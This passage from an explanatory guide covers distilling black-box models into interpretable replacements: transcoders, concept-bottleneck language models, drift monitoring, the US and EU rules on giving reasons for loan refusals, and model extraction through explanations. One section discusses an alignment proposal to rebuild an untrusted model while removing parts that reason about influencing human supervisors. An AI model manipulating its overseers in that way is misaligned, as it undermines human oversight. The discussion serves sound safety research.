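The lender should also expect the models to agree more on answers than on reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* compared eleven language models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. The median *r*² between two models was 0.718 for their answers, but 0.451 for how much deleting each sentence changed those answers. Some of the agreement on answers arose because both models were right. For one typical pair, the *r*² was 0.66 over all questions, but no more than 0.42 when calculated separately for questions whose correct answer was yes and those whose correct answer was no. The lender should therefore calculate fidelity separately for letters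 that ask for a payment holiday and letters that don't.

A language model is most useful as a teacher here when staff haven't already sorted thousands of letters, because it can label 20,000 overnight.

### Replacing inner layers with sparse parts

Researchers who want to understand a language model in general, not only on one task, try to rewrite its layers. Individual neurons make poor building blocks because each one typically responds to several unrelated things. According to one widely held hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in its activations and using only a few concepts at a time. Boix-Adserà's tree extraction relies on a similar condition.

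*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews sparse autoencoders, the main method for recovering those directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one very wide hidden layer. It is trained to reproduce the activations at some point in the language model while using only a few of its hidden units, called latents. People or other models then label each latent from the texts that activate it.

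An autoencoder copies activations but does none of the language model's work. A transcoder has the same form and learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer. For an input *a*, it minimises

$$\bigl\lVert \text{layer}(a) - D\,e(a)\bigr\rVert^2 + \text{a penalty on the number of active latents}$$

where *e*(*a*) is the list of latents and *D* holds the direction that each one adds to the output. This is distillation on the scale of one layer. The layer is the teacher, the transcoder is the student, and the transfer set consists of activations recorded while the model reads ordinary text.

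The copies are still poor replacements. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers passed GPT-4's activations through an autoencoder with 16 million latents. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. Narrowing the task helps here too. In GPT-2 small, a far smaller model, the reconstructions reduced performance by 40% when the autoencoders were trained on general text, but by only 10% when they were trained on text for the specific task.

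Small errors also accumulate when a developer replaces many layers. Suppose that a model has 24 layers, that each replacement preserves 98% of performance, and that the losses multiply. The whole model then keeps

$$0.98^{24} \approx 0.62$$

of its performance. Keeping 95% overall would require 99.8% from each layer. Real losses need not multiply. Later replacements can learn to correct earlier ones if developers train them together, while a layer that receives inputs unlike any in its training may do much worse than it did alone. Testing each layer separately therefore says little about the assembled model.

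In 2025, researchers at Anthropic built a "replacement model" by replacing one of the two main components of each layer with transcoders that write to all later layers. They kept the original model's attention, the other component, which moves information between words. For an 18-layer language model, their best version picked the same next token as the original about half of the time. To study a single prompt, they add the missing error back in at each layer and hold the attention patterns fixed, so that the output matches the original's exactly. Computing the errors requires running the original model, so this version can be used to explain one answer but not to replace the original.

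Error terms also don't explain anything, since Sharkey and colleagues describe them as containing "everything else". A linear model can predict much of the error from the original activations, so it is not just noise, and the latents are missing something systematic. A larger dictionary reduces the error, but in the extreme case it has one latent for every training example, which makes it a lookup table.

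The labels can also mislead. A latent labeled "words beginning with 'e'" may not respond to "elephant", because a separate latent for elephants already covers that word. The label would still be correct for nearly every example a person checks. Even perfect latents describe what passes between layers, not how the weights compute it.

In late 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. Each unit connects to only a few others, so people can trace the computation for simple tasks. These sparse models need far more computing power than dense ones to reach the same ability. The researchers also trained "bridges" that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense model, layer by layer. So far the bridges are used to study the dense model. If the translation became accurate enough, the sparse model would be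 a candidate to replace the dense one on the tasks that people had traced.

### Two things that resemble replacement

Some models are built to be interpretable from the start, without a teacher. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They first built a system that labels text with more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of training text. Just before the model's output stage, a concept module writes the model's internal state as a sum of concept vectors plus a remainder.

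The score of a possible next token *y* is the product of that state and a fixed vector *W_y*, so it splits exactly into one contribution per concept and a contribution from the remainder. With concept strengths *c_k*, concept vectors *e_k* and remainder *ρ*,

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_k c_k\,(e_k\cdot W_y) + \rho\cdot W_y$$

Someone who wants less of a concept in the output can lower its *c_k*, without retraining.

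The module accounts for 4% of the parameters. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller models trained with a wide range of budgets, the penalty for including the concept module stayed small and did not grow with scale. Larger models also relied more on the concepts and less on the remainder. These results are much better than those of earlier attempts at built-in interpretability, most of which Sharkey and colleagues judged uncompetitive at the start of 2025.

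Steerling-8B is a very large concept bottleneck, though, and has the same limits as other bottlenecks. The sum shows which concepts raised a word's score but not why those concepts were strong, because the transformer that sets the strengths is as hard to follow as any other. An organisation that already depends on a different language model also can't convert it into Steerling-8B. It would need to switch models and test the new one from scratch.

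The other lookalike is a student that talks. Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, start with a black box that estimates how much an advanced mathematics course would raise a student's chance of going to a four-year college. They break each estimate down into an average, a contribution from each characteristic, and a leftover that the contributions don't explain. In an illustration with a predicted chance of enrolment, the sum is

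$$0.31 = 0.23 + 0.09 - 0.02 + 0.01$$

with 0.09 for good earlier results in mathematics, −0.02 for low family income and 0.01 left over. They then train a language model with about 2 billion parameters to take the student's characteristics and produce the estimate, a recommendation and an explanation in plain English. It runs on an ordinary laptop, so the records need not leave the school.

The explanations passed an automatic audit 98.8% of the time and contained no invented figures. In a simulation, the language model reproduced correct estimates with a correlation above 0.90, but when given noisy estimates, it repeated their errors in equally confident prose. Pan and colleagues conclude that fluency is not evidence of correctness. They also found that when one action was much more common than the other, the recommendations drifted towards it.

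The audit compares each explanation with the black box's breakdown. It can't show that the language model reached its own estimate by adding those contributions, because nobody can trace the calculation through the model's 2 billion parameters. The company has replaced the original black box with a second one trained to describe it. An additive student trained on the same estimates would have made its predictions by adding up contributions, and a fixed template could have turned those contributions into sentences.

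### Rebuilding a network from descriptions of its parts

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have proposed a more ambitious replacement, which starts with a powerful model that nobody trusts. Automatic tools describe in words what each component does, such as detecting edges or recognizing a car from its wheels, windows and body. Developers then replace each component with a small model trained to imitate people carrying out the described function on many examples.

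The assembled model would fit its description because each part learned from people who were following that description. Developers could leave out parts they considered dangerous, such as those that reason about how to influence human supervisors. They could keep the original version of any component that was hard to describe but seemed harmless. To reduce running costs, they could then distil the assembled model into one network and use the readable version to check its answers.

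The small models are still networks, so people would trust them because of how they were trained, not because anyone had read them. This works only if a model that imitates people well on the examples also does so on new inputs of the same kind. Choosing the size of the parts is a harder problem. People can perfectly carry out a tiny step, such as checking whether two inputs are both active, but they learn nothing about the model's plans from it. A description of something as large as planning would reveal a dangerous aim, but people couldn't perform the function well enough to provide examples. The model may also rely on ideas that people have no words for. Nobody could yet supply the descriptions, because today's dictionaries of latents lose so much of a model's performance. A realistic first experiment would replace a few well-understood parts of an image network and measure the loss on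 perhaps a hundred pictures.

Even a successfully reconstructed system might not stay readable if it could learn. Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, argues that a short, elegant algorithm for intelligence would probably fill up with structure that "looks like noise". He cites a theorem by Shane Legg that a program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a certain complexity must itself be about that complex. Knowledge compressed as far as possible also has no pattern left for a reader to recognise. Transformers already fit this account, since their training procedure is fairly short and the trained models are very complicated.

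A reply to the essay makes the point more simply, using the fact that tyres are usually black. If this fact is in the source code, along with everything else a capable system knows, the code is too long for anyone to understand. If the system learns it, the readable code describes only the learning process. Another reply defends readable designs on the ground that they can rule out particular failures, even if not all of them.

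Wyeth calls his argument speculative, and parts of it rest on analogy. Legg's theorem concerns programs that can predict anything up to a given complexity, which is far more than most jobs require. A lender's tree and the linear model that sorts letters don't learn after deployment, so both stay as readable as they were when deployed. The objection applies to replacing a general assistant, which has to know a great deal and learn new things as it works. People could read the fixed parts of any replacement, but they would need another way to check what it had learned.

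## Running and updating the replacement over time

Once the student has passed its acceptance tests and taken over, the same application always gets the same decision for the same reason. The lender can file the four rows with each decision, so anyone who disputes a refusal three years later can recompute it by hand. The student's accuracy is less durable, because jobs, prices and borrowers change while the table keeps the default rates from the years when the lender fitted it.

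### Noticing that the student has gone stale

The mix of applicants may change, for example if the lender starts advertising to self-employed people. The lender can see this within days by counting how many applicants fall into each row. It takes longer to notice that the same kind of applicant has become riskier, because that shows only when loans fail.

Suppose interest rates rise and high debts become harder to repay. The third row of the lender's tree, for people with a debt ratio above 40% and at least two years in the job, predicts a 7% default rate. The lender expects 35 defaults out of 500 such loans, with a standard deviation of 5.7. If 55 default, that is 3.5 standard deviations more than expected, and the row's true risk is probably above the lender's limit of 10%.

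The lender gets no new repayment records from the rows where it refuses everyone, so it can't learn from its own data whether those applicants have become safer. As a test, it could approve 200 randomly chosen applicants from the 12% row. At $10,000 per default, the test would cost about $240,000, minus the interest from those who repay, and would measure the row's default rate to within about 4.5 percentage points.

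The lender can get a quicker warning by keeping the old teacher running in the background to score every application without making any decisions. Suppose the teacher disagreed with the student on 5% of applications in the acceptance tests. With 200,000 applications a year, the lender should expect about 190 disagreements a week. A week with 250 is more than four standard deviations above that and suggests that the lender is getting more of the kinds of applicants on whom the models disagree. But both models learned from the same old loans. If all high-debt borrowers have become riskier, both will underestimate the risk, and the number of disagreements may not change.

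Sending every disagreement to a loan officer would mean 10,000 reviews a year, or 2,500 hours at 15 minutes each. It would also let the black box influence those decisions again.

An unfamiliar application is a better reason to involve a person. The rule for flagging such applications should be readable too, such as flagging any value outside the range that covers 99% of past applicants. With 20 independent features, this rule would send 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, of applicants to a loan officer, so the range has to be wider when there are many features. A controller usually can't wait for a person, so it needs a safe default, such as the conservative controller that Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest for the power grid.

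### Freezing, refitting or distilling again

Freezing the student makes sense when checking a new version would be a greater burden than the old version's errors. For example, if engineers have proved a decision-tree controller safe, changing a single split could invalidate the proof. However, the proof also assumes certain equations about the machine, which may become inaccurate as a motor wears out, even if the tree stays the same.

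The smallest update keeps the tree's conditions and re-estimates only the percentages. In the example, the third row's percentage rises from 7% to 11%, its decision changes to "decline", and the rest of the table stays the same. Refitting the whole tree may improve predictions, but it can change every condition.

For either kind of refit, new outcomes are usually a better basis than the old teacher's estimates, which are out of date. After several years of lending, most leaves also have enough recorded outcomes that no teacher is needed.

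Distilling again is worthwhile if a new teacher has information that the lender's own outcomes lack, as a newer foundation model might. The lender should compare the new student with a directly trained model, as it did the first time. Retraining the teacher will lower the existing student's fidelity to it, but that alone is not a reason to update if the student's decisions are as good as before. A company that buys its scores and records no outcomes can't tell whether the seller's new model is an improvement.

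### Comparing two versions

A readable student lets the lender see what an update will do before it affects anyone. Every applicant falls into one row of the old tree and one row of the new tree, so two four-row trees divide all possible applicants into at most 16 groups. The lender can list the groups whose decision changes and count the people in each. Two additive models with the same features are just as easy to compare, because their difference is also an additive model:

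$$s_{\text{new}}(x)-s_{\text{old}}(x) = \Delta\beta_0+\sum_j\bigl[f_j^{\text{new}}(x_j)-f_j^{\text{old}}(x_j)\bigr]$$

where Δ*β₀* is the change in the constant. With 20 features, a reviewer has 20 difference curves to read. With two black boxes, the lender can only compare outputs on the applications it happens to try.

Trees often look very different after a refit. *Stable Update of Regression Trees* (2024) notes that small changes in the data can lead to very different splits. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) gives the example of a doctor's decision aid that changes notably when its developers retrain it. Both propose ways to train trees that change less.

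*Stable Update of Regression Trees* focuses on keeping predictions similar, but a lender also needs the reasons to stay similar. A new tree could agree with the old one on 98% of applicants and still split on income where the old one used the debt ratio. An applicant refused for a high debt ratio might spend a year paying off debt and then be refused by the new tree for low income. The lender can reduce this risk by keeping each old split unless a new one does better on held-out loans by a margin set in advance.

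Additive curves should change more predictably, at least where there is plenty of data. A curve's height over an interval is roughly an average over the applicants in it. At a default rate of 7%, the standard error is 0.6 percentage points with 2,000 applicants in the interval and 2.6 with 100. So a refit should barely move the middle of a curve but may bend its ends, where there are few applicants. Correlated features can cause larger changes, because a refit may lower one curve and raise another while the total stays almost the same.

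### Editing by experts

Experts can also correct a readable student by hand. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for editing the curves of additive models. In its example, doctors examining a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia expect the risk to rise gradually from age 81 to age 87, so they edit that part of the learned curve to match. If the curve's height is 0.2 at 81 and 0.8 at 87, a straight line between those points sets it to 0.5 at 84, regardless of the value learned from the data.

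The tool shows how each edit changes the model's performance and which patients it affects. It also keeps a history, so the doctors can record their reasons and undo a change. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which describes the same tool, points out that users can edit each curve independently because the model only adds the curves up. This lets the doctors correct the model by hand, which nobody could do with 600 trees.

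The pneumonia example shows what the tool can do, but not that patients fare better under an edited model. An edit can also fail to achieve its purpose. If a lender flattens the postcode curve to stop the model from favouring rich areas, the income and debt curves may still favour them. The next refit will also restore the old postcode curve unless the lender constrains the fit to keep it flat.

### The duty to give reasons in the United States

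Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, a US lender that refuses a complete application has 30 days to notify the applicant. The lender must give specific reasons or tell her that she has a right to them. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and must include every principal one. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The comments add that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her.

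An exact student makes the reasons accurate, but with an additive model the lender still has to decide which contributions were the principal ones. The comments accept at least two methods. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each feature with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. In this example, more points mean a safer borrower:

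| Feature | Her points | Average, just passed | Gap | Average, all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 12 | 22 | −10 | 24 | −12 |
| Time in job | 5 | 12 | −7 | 13 | −8 |
| Missed payments | 20 | 24 | −4 | 31 | −11 |
| Income | 18 | 17 | +1 | 21 | −3 |

Both methods rank the debt ratio as the main reason, but one ranks time in the job second and the other ranks missed payments second. The choice of background rows for SHAP can change the reasons in the same way. The lender should pick one method and keep using it.

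The duty also covers decisions by the people who back up the model. If a loan officer refuses an unfamiliar application, the reasons must be factors that the officer reviewed. If a borderline score led to the review, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review. If the tree uses an outside credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to disclose that score along with the key factors behind it (usually up to four), which the tree can't supply.

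The duty is still in force in December 2026. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including a circular on giving reasons for decisions by complex algorithms, but withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal the regulation it explained. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the circular among the withdrawn documents.

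Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none to the duty to give reasons. One removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking rule could count as discrimination because of its results. A readable rule that refuses far more women than men without using gender is therefore now harder to challenge under the regulation. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that two organisations sued over the changes on 29 October.

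Some states go further. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). A bank that uses a tree with three inputs would have little data to show.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

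In the leading European case, an operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. Yet the information the agency gave her described her credit standing as very good.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It must also be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough.

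An exact explanation can therefore fail the test. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had listed the minimum that CK should receive: her data, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the intervals within which everyone gets the same value. An additive student consists of exactly this information, so a lender could print it immediately. But few customers could work through 20 tables, and the lender would still have to explain the result in a few plain sentences. The four-row tree comes much closer to passing the test without further explanation.

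A replacement does help with the other problem in the case, that CK could not check what the agency told her. The expert wanted her to receive a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could test the explanation against them. With a published tree, she could apply the rules to her own data.

Companies can't avoid the duty simply by claiming a trade secret. Lawyers Week's *CJEU, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* reports that the Court rejected national rules that generally exclude access on that ground. When a secret is at stake, the dispute can be heard in private, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

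Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, so it can cover cases where a loan officer makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* notes that the right exists only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

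Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113* of the Act, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the provisions that classify such systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. So someone whose application a lender refuses today probably can't rely on Article 86 yet.

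When a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation, an exact account of the student model will give her only part of it. The lender will also have to explain what role the student played in the decision, for example whether a loan officer could overrule the model. None of these laws requires an interpretable model, and an exact reason doesn't make a refusal lawful or the data behind it correct.

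### What explanations give away

Exact reasons also help outsiders copy the model. The lender's tree refuses people in two of its rows. An outsider who sees one refusal letter from each row, with the full conditions, can work out the whole policy, because everyone else gets a loan. If the letters list only the factors, as the US rules allow, an outsider can still find the 40% threshold to within 0.1 percentage points by submitting ten test applications, each halving the remaining range.

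Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, fear that companies will keep using black boxes to avoid such copying. Their method, Faithful Defense, gives each person a true reason that applies to as few other people as possible. It works on decision sets, in which the lender refuses anyone who meets all the conditions of at least one rule:

1. If an explanation from an earlier refusal also fits the new applicant, reuse it, since it reveals nothing new.
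2. Otherwise, find a rule *r* that she meets.
3. Add a set *A* of up to *l* further conditions that are also true of her, chosen to minimise

$$\text{number of past applicants who meet every condition in } r\cup A$$

Suppose 800 past applicants had a debt ratio above 40% and had been in their job for under two years. The letter could add "an income below $50,000", which is true of 300 of them, and "exactly one missed payment", which leaves 60. The letter is true, because the lender refuses everyone who meets all four conditions, but an outsider learns the decision for only 60 of the 800.

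Finding the best set of conditions is NP-hard. A fast approximation adds one condition at a time, always choosing the one that excludes the most people. It is guaranteed to exclude at least 63% as many people as the best set would, and it usually takes less than a tenth of a second.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three credit datasets. They simulated an attacker who submits 2,000 applications, chosen in one of three ways, and trains a copy of the model on the answers. In one kind of attack, the attacker takes a refused application and moves one value just past the limit given in its explanation, for example from $5,000 to $5,001.

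| Dataset | Applications | Accuracy of rules | Accuracy of boosted trees | False positives from LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit | 10,459 | 71.3% | 73.0% | 19.8% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 75.5% | 75.5% | 15.7% |
| Loan approval | 480 | 84.4% | 83.3% | 3.3% |

LIME was not a suitable alternative because its explanations, when treated as rules, wrongly refused up to a fifth of the applicants whom the model approved, as the last column shows. Explanations from Faithful Defense wrongly refused none of them.

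On all three datasets, the new explanations covered fewer of the refused test cases than either the original rules or rules with randomly chosen extra conditions. On the two larger datasets, the attacker's copy was also usually less accurate, and sometimes hardly better than a copy made without any explanations. The benefit was less clear on the smallest dataset. Against the attack that moves one value at a time, Faithful Defense sometimes protected the model slightly less well than LIME after about 1,000 queries, because an attacker can build true statements into the copy. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that no method stops an attacker who can make enough queries.

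The added conditions create a legal problem that the study doesn't resolve. Zhong and colleagues call the letter about income faithful because the lender could have split its rule in two at an income of $50,000 without changing any decision. But under the CFPB's comments, reasons must relate only to factors the system actually scored, and the lender's tree doesn't score income. A US lender would be safer adding conditions only on features the tree uses, though this would hide less. A letter with three extra conditions, the main setting in the tests, could also easily exceed the four reasons the CFPB considers helpful.

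The applicant can also lose out, since she might spend a year trying to raise her income when that would make no difference. Zhong and colleagues state that the method doesn't aim to tell people what to change, because that would reveal which features the model uses. Reusing old explanations also makes the reason she receives depend on who applied before her, so she could get a different reason from the same tree in another year.

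The method requires rules, so an additive model has to be converted first. Zhong and colleagues convert the model's curves into a tree, then take one rule from each path that ends in a refusal. They describe the conversion as efficient for sparse models whose curves have few steps. The tree can be enormous for a model that adds up many small effects, as it was for the count of warning signs.

How much the lender benefits from keeping the rules secret depends partly on what applicants would do if they knew them. Paying off debts to get below 40% probably makes someone a safer borrower, but moving a loan into a partner's name only makes them look safer. The lender can watch for such responses by counting applicants on each side of the threshold. If ratios of 38% to 40% used to be about as common as ratios of 40% to 42% but become twice as common, people have probably learned the rule. If the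 people just below the threshold also start to default more often, the lender should check their debts more carefully or re-estimate their row.
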